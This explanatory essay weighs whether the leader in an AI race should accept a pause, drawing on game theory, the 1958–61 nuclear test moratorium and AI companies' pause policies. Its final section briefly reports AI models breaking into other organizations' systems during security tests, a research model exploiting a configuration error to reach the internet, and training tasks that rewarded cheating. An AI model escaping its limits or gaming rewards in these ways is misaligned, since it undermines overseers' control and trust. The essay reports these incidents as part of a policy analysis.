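# Should the Leader in an AI Race Accept a Pause?

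## What the leader and the follower each stand to gain or lose

A pause in artificial intelligence (AI) is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI systems, during which safety research and the use of existing systems may continue. Proponents usually fear that developers will lose control of what they build, especially if it is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. In a race between two parties, the leader is the one whose AI systems are currently more capable, and the follower (some authors write "laggard") is the other. A pause is most awkward for the leader, which may avert a disaster by stopping but may also lose its lead.

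The parties can be states or companies. Among states, the United States leads China by about eight months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Among companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another and with Chinese developers. The two levels are hard to separate because a government that restrains its own companies worries about foreign ones. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

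### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival countries. In it, developers use compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) to serve customers, to do research that makes AI more capable, and to do safety research. The pause stops only the capability research and the adoption of new methods that would raise capability.

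Gan also separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of using a model of a given capability. A pause immediately removes the danger of training. The danger of use remains but shrinks as safety researchers learn more, so a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe without eliminating it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of a training run as its main test for what counts as capability research. Its draft treaty bans any run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. It requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and it leaves smaller runs and today's AI services alone. It also restricts research on algorithms, since better algorithms would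 make models more capable even if training runs grew no larger. The halt could last decades, which is long for something called temporary.

The stock of chips keeps growing during a pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone pauses. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, calls the feared result a "compute overhang", where developers end the pause with much more hardware than they started with and progress comes in one jump.

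### Stopping alone and stopping together

A pause can be unilateral, where one party halts while the other continues, or mutual, where both halt. Public debate often confuses the two. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes this confusion with a supporter who keeps proposing a treaty with China and an opponent who keeps replying that America must not stop alone. Hardly anyone in the debate wants America to stop alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that a single company could stop tomorrow, but predicts that this would change little except which company is in front.

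How much a leader loses by pausing unilaterally depends on its lead, which can be measured in several ways. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's systems are than the follower's. The lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. It can be longer than the lag because a follower advances partly through diffusion, the flow of the leader's methods and knowledge through publication, copying, hiring or theft, and has less left to absorb as it gets closer to the leader. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause.

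A leader that is far enough ahead might still pause alone. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader waits until it is on the verge of dangerous AI and then uses almost its whole lead for safety work. However, the leader may not know where that verge is or how long its lead is. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a twelve-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. The scenario assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Under the scenario's assumptions, a leader could get nearly all the safety benefit of a one-year mutual pause by pausing alone. But it would lose its lead, because the follower would catch up by the twelfth month, whereas a mutual pause would preserve the capability gap.

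### The four outcomes and how the parties rank them

Each party either stops or races, so there are four possible outcomes. If both stop, the danger falls and neither gains on the other. If only the leader stops, the follower closes in and may pass it. If only the follower stops, the leader pulls away, though its own work remains dangerous. If both race, the leader will probably win, unless one of them causes a catastrophe first. A rational party's choice depends on how it ranks these outcomes.

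In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer both pausing to both racing. Axios applied the term to both AI companies and countries in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gan also assumes this ranking of outcomes, and builds it from a few invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split evenly if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that races alone takes all the control and gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, so it gains by breaking the deal even if it is certain its rival will keep it. If the rival races, racing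 yields 1.0 and pausing only 0.6. Both countries therefore race, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to stop if the other stops, and races only from fear that it will not. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence fits this description, because racing could bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home, and a country that raced alone would still face those dangers. The table sets their payoffs for the leader beside Gan's. (Their printed grid appears to swap the two middle figures; the order here follows their written definition.)

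| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma (Gan's payoffs) | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman's payoffs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 2.5 | 10 |
| Only the leader stops | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only the follower stops | 3.2 | 2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. In the trust dilemma, mutual stopping and mutual racing are both stable, since neither party gains by changing course alone. Each party's choice therefore depends on how confident it is that the other will stop. With the payoffs in the right-hand column, if the leader thinks the follower will stop with probability x, it expects 10x from stopping and 1 + x from racing. It should stop if x is above 1/9 (about 11%). In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence makes stopping the better choice, so an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by making it likely that a party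 that cheats is caught and loses the advantage.

The same race can change from one kind of dilemma to the other as the danger changes. If the chance of catastrophe when one country races alone in Gan's example were 35% instead of 20%, racing alone would yield 0.65 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.45. That is just under the 2.5 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, makes the general argument. Writers who disagree about the label often do so because they disagree about how likely and how terrible a catastrophe would be.

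At the other extreme, racing may be so safe or so lucrative that both sides would rather race than stop together. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and it leaves the parties nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which every round is a deadlock. Each player receives 2 if both choose unsafe development and 1 if both choose safe development. Over the whole game, though, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk. Once that risk passes about 13%, both would be better off always choosing safety, although the unsafe choice still has the higher payoff in each round.

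### The leader's sum

A leader should accept a pause if the lower chance of catastrophe outweighs the lower chance of winning. To put this as an inequality, let winning be worth 1, catastrophe 0, and losing without a catastrophe L. If the leader races, let c be the chance of catastrophe and w its chance of winning provided that no catastrophe occurs. Let c′ and w′ be the same chances if it accepts the pause. It should accept if

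(1 − c′) × [w′ + (1 − w′) × L] > (1 − c) × [w + (1 − w) × L]

Each side of the inequality multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the average value of the race to a survivor. The winner's advantage, 1 − L, is how much better it is to win the race than to lose it when no catastrophe occurs.

With numbers invented for illustration, racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. Pausing lowers those chances to 5% and 60%. If winning is worth 1, losing 0.3 and catastrophe 0, racing has an expected value of 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.632, and pausing has an expected value of 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.684. In this example, the leader should accept the pause as long as its chance of winning afterward stays above about 52%.

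That margin shrinks if the leader sees losing as worse. If losing is worth 0, the same as catastrophe, racing yields 0.56 and pausing yields 0.57, and the break-even chance of winning rises to about 59%. The leader should still accept the pause, but a small mistake about the follower's intentions would reverse the answer. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if America holds back. If that government considers Chinese dominance no better than losing control, it will build superintelligence.

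Many people would object that human extinction is far worse than coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by subtracting a separate penalty for catastrophe in its version of the leader's inequality, and this penalty can be larger than the whole value of winning. It makes a large difference in the invented example. With losing back at 0.3 and catastrophe worth −1, racing yields 0.432 and pausing 0.634, and the leader should accept as long as its chance of winning stays above about 30%.

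### The follower's sum

The follower can use the same inequality, but it starts from a weaker position and may expect a pause to either help or hurt its chances.

A follower that is almost certain to lose can still gain from a mutual pause, provided that losing is tolerable. If the invented dangers are still 20% for racing and 5% for pausing, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0.3, a follower with a 5% chance of winning gets 0.268 from racing. A mutual pause would give it 0.285 even if it then had no chance of winning, because losing safely is better than losing dangerously. The online essay *Pause From Behind* bases a strategy on this reasoning, in which the follower stops openly and the leader can then stop too because nobody is close behind. But if losing is worth 0, the follower gains nothing from a safer loss and may as well gamble on its 5% chance of winning.

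A follower that expects to close the gap may do better by racing. Suppose it has a 45% chance of winning if the race continues, but a pause would freeze it in second place with a 20% chance. If losing is again valued at 0.3, racing is worth 0.492 and pausing 0.418, so it should refuse even though a pause makes catastrophe much less likely. China may be in a similar position. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that China believes it can catch up, and that it worries more about falling further behind than about groups outside government misusing dangerous models. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, written for the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts described American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* claims that China has the stronger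 reason to stop because it is losing, an argument that holds for a follower that expects to keep losing.

### What the sums leave open

The chance of winning after a pause is the hardest figure to estimate in any of these calculations. The leader in the example puts it at 60%, based on its answers to three questions.

Whether the leader should accept a pause depends partly on how much it would have to trust the follower. The follower may sign without meaning to stop, or may change its mind later, so the leader has to judge how likely that is and how much of the risk it can bear.

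Another factor is whether verification is possible. Verification means checking, without relying on the other side's word, that it is keeping the agreement. Its main purpose is to catch a secret advance, in which a party covertly resumes development during the pause (some authors call this a breakout). Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead. Even a perfect inspection offers no protection if it reports after the response window, which is the time a party has to detect a secret advance and respond before the advance becomes decisive.

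The last consideration is whether the gap widens or narrows during the pause. Even if both sides keep their word, the follower may keep buying chips and learning from what the leader has already published, so the leader may be fewer months ahead when the pause ends than when it began.

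## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the United States led the Soviet Union in nuclear weapon design, and the Soviet Union proposed that both countries stop testing. American officials argued over whether a halt would preserve their lead, whether the Soviets would cheat, and whether anyone could detect it. Many of the minutes and memoranda from this debate are now public, chiefly in the State Department's historical series, Foreign Relations of the United States.

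A halt to testing was only a partial pause. Each side could keep its weapons, build more and design new ones, but could not explode a new warhead to find out whether it worked. Public pressure for a halt came largely from fear of radioactive fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. It also cites a government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

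### The Soviet offer

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its nuclear tests, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the United States and Britain to do the same. An *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States summarizes President Dwight Eisenhower's reply, in which he pointed out that the Soviets had just finished a test series "of unprecedented intensity." The United States was about to begin its own series, Hardtack, in the Pacific. If it had accepted at once, it would have given up those results while the Soviets kept theirs.

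Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had tried to preempt the Soviet announcement, which American intelligence expected. A few days beforehand, he suggested that Eisenhower declare a two-year halt to begin after Hardtack. Dulles recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* that military leaders strongly opposed the idea, as did Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought allies might conclude that the United States had become frightened. Dulles dropped the idea, and Khrushchev got the credit for stopping first.

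Over the summer Eisenhower moved toward a halt, but he wanted the important tests done first. In July he told Dulles that he was inclined to have the commission add to Hardtack any tests it really needed (Greene, 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*). On August 22 he offered to stop for a year if the Soviets and the British did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva on October 31. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, which ended the Soviet unilateral pause after about six months.

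### Who was ahead, and who would gain by stopping

Eisenhower's science advisers made the technical case for accepting a pause. In October 1957 the physicist Isidor Rabi told him that more tests would give the United States better weapons, "but relatively the Soviets will catch up with us." Rabi believed that the warhead for the Soviets' new intercontinental missile would have a flaw that they would discover if they kept testing. According to the *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) in Foreign Relations of the United States, Eisenhower recalled often saying that if the United States was ahead, it should stop testing "in order to freeze our advantage." Strauss objected that the Soviets could always "steal our secrets," which would let them gain even if nobody tested.

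A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, with members from the weapons laboratories, the military and the CIA, then assessed the American lead. Its *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, predicted that by the end of 1958 the United States "should be ahead of the USSR in nearly all weight classes" of warhead, with tested designs weighing from 100 to 20,000 pounds. But the Soviets would probably have warheads good enough to "satisfy most of their major military needs."

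The panel also expected the gap to narrow, whether or not testing continued. There is a practical limit to the explosive power of a warhead of a given weight, and the Americans were already close to it for heavy warheads. The Soviets had further to go, so if testing continued they would probably improve faster until the two countries were level. A halt would make it much harder for them to develop more powerful warheads, but leaks and espionage would still help them. The panel assumed that Soviet capabilities would "tend to approach those of the U.S. even without testing." Its members could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage.

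The President's Science Advisory Committee met in Puerto Rico that April to discuss the panel's findings. It concluded that a halt would leave the United States technically superior "for at least several years, a position which could not otherwise be maintained," according to a record of its work (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959). In August the White House science office argued in a paper attached to Keeny's *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster* that an earlier halt would have left the United States with a much greater advantage.

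The Defense Department accepted much of this analysis but still opposed a halt. In a paper that Lay (1958) circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, Deputy Secretary Donald Quarles agreed that the Soviets would close the gap more slowly without tests. But he argued that a lead in warhead design was a poor guide to which country needed tests more, because the Soviets could make up for cruder warheads with larger missiles, better accuracy or greater numbers. The United States still wanted warheads for missile defense, improved versions of its long-range missiles, and cheap small weapons for the battlefield. He and the Joint Chiefs therefore expected a halt to work to the "distinct disadvantage" of the United States unless it was part of a wider disarmament agreement.

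American officials reasoned differently about ballistic missiles, where they thought the Soviets were ahead. Dulles told a meeting in April 1958 that a halt to missile testing might leave the Soviets with a working missile force and the United States without one. The minutes, attached to Dulles's *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), also show that the science advisers were very worried that the Soviets would propose such a halt. A country has reason to pause a technology in which it leads while continuing to develop one in which it trails.

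The Soviets proposed a halt even though they trailed in the technology. Burr and Montford report that State Department analysts suspected the Soviets saw a halt as a "relatively cheap way" to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The proposal also won the Soviets favorable publicity. Dulles feared that if the United States kept testing it might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies, and he asked whether better weapons were worth "moral isolation." Eisenhower objected that the Atomic Energy Commission's position offered nothing except an endless arms race.

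### Checking for secret tests

The best-known opponent who expected cheating was the physicist Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who argued that the Soviets could test underground undetected. Proving such a violation required instruments to register the explosion, analysts to distinguish it from an earthquake, and inspectors to find the site and drill for radioactive samples. Explosions in the atmosphere were much easier to identify because they released radioactive debris, sound waves and a radio pulse, while an underground explosion might produce only a tremor.

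Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to design a monitoring system. They agreed that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT, and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They also discussed a network of 650 posts that could identify explosions down to one kiloton, according to the August 1958 *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the underground estimates rested on a single test of 1.7 kilotons. The scientists left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors.

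A second American series, Hardtack II, then seemed to undermine the plan. Air Force analysts concluded from its underground explosions that small tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and that earthquakes of the relevant size were more common. Strauss (1958) recorded in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that Teller told him tests as large as 20 kilotons could now pass undetected. When the Americans presented the new findings in January 1959, the Soviets dismissed them as a "diversion." The Soviets had some reason to do so. According to Burr and Montford, the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody discovered the error for several years.

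Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out that a cheater could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The blast would press more gently on the distant walls than on rock packed around the bomb, so the tremor would be weaker. A panel estimated that muffling a ten-kiloton test would require a cavity of about a million cubic meters, or a sphere 124 meters across. The panel doubted that this was practical but found no flaw in the theory.

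In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told Eisenhower that a cavity could in theory weaken the seismic signal from an underground test by a factor of 200. A 100-kiloton test would then look like a half-kiloton one. Using the mistaken earthquake data, he estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 disturbances of at least that size each year. Unless inspectors visited all of them, they would have almost no chance of catching even one of a series of small tests. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests."

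Eisenhower's previous science adviser, James Killian, had proposed a less demanding standard. He argued in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* that no system would be foolproof, but that monitoring could make evasion "very costly and very uncertain." The CIA expected the Soviets not to cheat if they ran a substantial risk of being caught. It thought they would either comply or find an excuse to denounce the agreement openly. Conservative Republicans in the Senate nevertheless demanded an ironclad system.

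Inspections on Soviet soil became the main obstacle. The Soviets first demanded what amounted to a veto over each visit, and in 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed annual number instead. The two sides never agreed on the number. The United States and Britain asked for 20 a year in 1960, would accept as few as 12 in 1961, and had come down to between 8 and 10 by early 1963. President John Kennedy privately authorized his negotiator to settle for five. The Soviets offered three in 1960, proposed a treaty with none in 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962.

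Both sides also cared about what inspectors might see besides tests. Eisenhower wanted observers in the Soviet Union partly to open up a closed society. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A follower may therefore refuse inspection to hide its weakness, even if it intends to keep the agreement. The leader cannot tell whether the follower is hiding weakness or planning to cheat.

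### How the moratorium ended

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire and that the United States was "free" to resume testing, but it chose not to. By the spring of 1960 negotiators were close to a compromise. A treaty would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as underground tests above about 20 kilotons. A moratorium would cover smaller underground tests while scientists improved detection. Leaders planned to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris, but the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1 and the summit failed.

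Both sides had paused testing without inspections. In mid-1960 Under Secretary of State Douglas Dillon feared that the Soviets might break off the talks, declare their own moratorium, and then "test at will," while the United States would have to announce any resumption, according to a *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in Foreign Relations of the United States. In 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser asked whether the Soviets were already cheating. CIA director Allen Dulles could not rule it out, and said that detecting a small test would be a "matter of luck."

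Kennedy asked a group of scientists led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the United States needed to resume testing. They saw no urgent technical need and thought the country would keep some superiority for a while without tests. In July, Kennedy decided to prepare for tests "not earlier than 1962."

The Soviets resumed testing first. They announced the decision on August 31, during a crisis over Berlin, and exploded a bomb the next day. American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once. Herbert Scoville of the CIA later said that the Soviets had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring and had worked vigorously on designs since 1958 (*Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Foreign Relations of the United States). On October 30 they exploded a 50-megaton bomb, equal to 50 million tons of TNT.

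The United States was less ready. Kennedy wanted its first test to be larger than the first Soviet one, which had yielded 100 kilotons or more. The Atomic Energy Commission could not arrange a large test by September 15, and the one it carried out that day yielded 2.6 kilotons. Kennedy did not authorize atmospheric tests until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets resumed. Part of that delay was his own choice, because he worried about world opinion and hoped for a last-minute agreement.

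Burr and Montford report that the superpowers tested more than 200 weapons during 1961 and 1962. In 1958, Bethe's panel had predicted that laboratories would use a temporary halt to build up a "backlog of ideas" for testing afterward. The feared compute overhang in AI is similar, except that chips would accumulate during the pause instead of ideas.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments became more interested in an agreement but still could not agree on inspections. In July 1963 they and the British set that issue aside and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspectors on each other's territory. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes the result as the first important arms control treaty between the Cold War rivals. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers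 made underground testing routine and kept improving their weapons.

### What the leader gained and what it risked

The science advisers' main prediction held up fairly well. After nearly three years without tests, Panofsky's group still considered the United States ahead. In December 1961, even after the new Soviet tests, American and British experts agreed that the United States "retains over-all nuclear advantage," but warned that the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if it did not resume atmospheric testing. In July 1962 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara advised Kennedy that a comprehensive ban was "likely to be to the advantage of the United States." These were American estimates of a secretive rival, and nobody could rule out small hidden tests, but they do not suggest that the United States lost its lead by stopping.

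The greater risk came at the restart, when one side had a full program ready and the other did not. Officials had recognized part of this danger in 1958. Bethe's panel warned that weapons groups would deteriorate rapidly if their staff believed a halt was permanent, and Dulles preferred a 24-month suspension to a 36-month one because the shorter period would help keep people in the laboratories. General Alfred Gruenther, one of Dulles's advisers, warned that resuming tests at all would be politically hard.

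The United States' unreadiness to resume testing embarrassed Kennedy, but it seems to have done little military harm. In April 1962 American analysts thought a Soviet technical breakthrough was unlikely, but that the Soviets had gained "political and psychological advantages" from their tests. The United States would probably have done better to accept the same halt while keeping a test series ready, although the other side may mistake such readiness for a plan to break the agreement. When the Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 treaty, they attached conditions about further testing and better monitoring.

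### Where the comparison with AI fails

A large nuclear explosion can be detected from thousands of kilometers away. The disputed cases were small or muffled underground tests, and Bethe's panel thought that with good monitoring the Soviets could not use secret tests to improve their weapons much, except at small yields. A secret AI training run produces no comparable signal, and it could put the follower ahead. The compromise of 1963 is therefore hard to copy, because a ban on only what can be detected from abroad could not be expected to cover the most important work.

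The test halt also addressed a different danger than an AI pause would. Strauss argued that nuclear war, not testing, threatened humanity, and the halt left both arsenals intact. Eisenhower had to weigh a modest military risk from stopping against concerns about fallout and alliances and the hope of later disarmament. Proponents of an AI pause think that developing the next system could itself cause a catastrophe. If they are right, a leader in AI has more to gain from stopping than Eisenhower did.

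An AI leader may also have more to lose if the other side cheats. Existing nuclear weapons could still deter an attack, even if the rival had newer ones. During the Berlin crisis, officers of the Joint Staff remarked that Khrushchev must know the United States could knock Russia "off the map." Falling behind in warhead design would have been unwelcome but survivable, so the winner's advantage in the leader's sum was small. Older AI systems might give no such protection against a follower that had secretly built superintelligence. The United States could take nearly eight months to resume atmospheric testing, but an AI leader might have much less time to respond.

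## Companies asked to stop first, from the 2023 open letter to Anthropic's 2026 delay

The first prominent call for an AI pause went to companies. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which put it clearly in the lead. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a pause.

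### A ceiling at the leader's level

The request was narrower than its critics often assumed. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue, that existing products could stay on the market, and that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such large models. It suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure of a model's power.

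Even so, the proposal treated the leader and its followers differently. It capped training at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, so OpenAI would have had to stop at once. A company that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have kept training until it did.

Some of the people who signed ran such companies. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, head of Conjecture, a smaller laboratory. The best known was Elon Musk, who had registered an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on March 9, thirteen days before the date on the letter. The registration became public in April, and he formally announced the company in July.

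The dates show that Musk had something to gain from a halt at OpenAI, though he had also been warning about AI for years. According to the institute, its own staff wrote the letter with advice from AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories, including Musk, first saw it when they were asked to sign.

To the worry that others would catch up, the institute replied that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that may be uncontrollable, which amounts to saying that the race is a trust dilemma. It also said that six months is too short to catch up. That may have been true, but a follower can still gain a lot of ground in that time. In Gan's main scenario, where a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, a six-month halt would leave the leader ahead by a smaller margin. The institute also conceded that the safety measures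 it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause long enough to finish them would have given followers more time to catch up.

The institute believed that the leading companies wanted to pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. None of the companies made such a commitment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI might therefore have accepted at least part of the pause with little change to its plans, but it did not promise to.

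### Anthropic's promise to stop, and how it changed

In September 2023, six months after the letter, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, whether or not other companies made the same promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until early 2026, still called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

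The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. At first Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it said it would also press the American government to act.

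On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise. Its reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company had not yet faced that situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

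Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The February text defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

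Anthropic will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. In that case, it will wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Under the new rule, if Anthropic leads the race, it must delay until it can argue convincingly that the danger of catastrophe is contained. Press accounts reported the condition about the lead correctly, but they made the rule sound less demanding than it is by saying that Anthropic would delay only if it also saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

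The larger weakness is that the two situations leave out the most likely one, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor careful competitors, and it has not promised to delay in that case. The danger from racing is probably also greatest then. A company that feared being overtaken would write the rule this way, because it would give up only time it could spare.

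Anthropic later softened the point. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July it had written in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the listed cases, which leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked the February revision because they thought that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning, and might have pushed governments to act. A published report admitting to high risk would attract less attention. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modeled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken those policies.

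They viewed the revision more favorably after studying it more closely, particularly because they valued the safety goals and regular risk reports that Anthropic would now publish. They were also less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise, it would have either paused and fallen behind or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much danger its models added. They preferred an open admission to a commitment that the company would not keep. They added that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

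Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, defended the change but acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had made it easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast," and that the company was responsible for this confusion. The episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a leader will commit in advance to stopping alone. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and it withdrew the central promise before any pause under the policy had made it lose its place in the race.

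### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless halted some training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. Most of these halts affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Anthropic's later delay affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.

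| Company | When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI | Summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| Anthropic | August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
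| OpenAI | September–October | Training of its most capable models | Resumed by October 24 |
| Anthropic | From November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI described its first halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the time to isolate its training systems and expand the monitoring of its models, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." The monitoring will continue afterward, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

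eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that the halt was still narrower than the word suggests. Altman said publicly that OpenAI still expected to release "great new models soon" and that the halt would affect later ones. According to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, he also said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped again after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access.

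Anthropic gave its account on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for review. The company also disclosed slowdowns from before the incidents. During the April freeze, it checked its training tasks for flaws that rewarded cheating and flagged more than 10% of the tasks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

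A halt of a few weeks can help when engineers know what they need to fix. It is less likely to settle an open research question, such as how to be sure a model will behave as intended once it is more capable than its developers.

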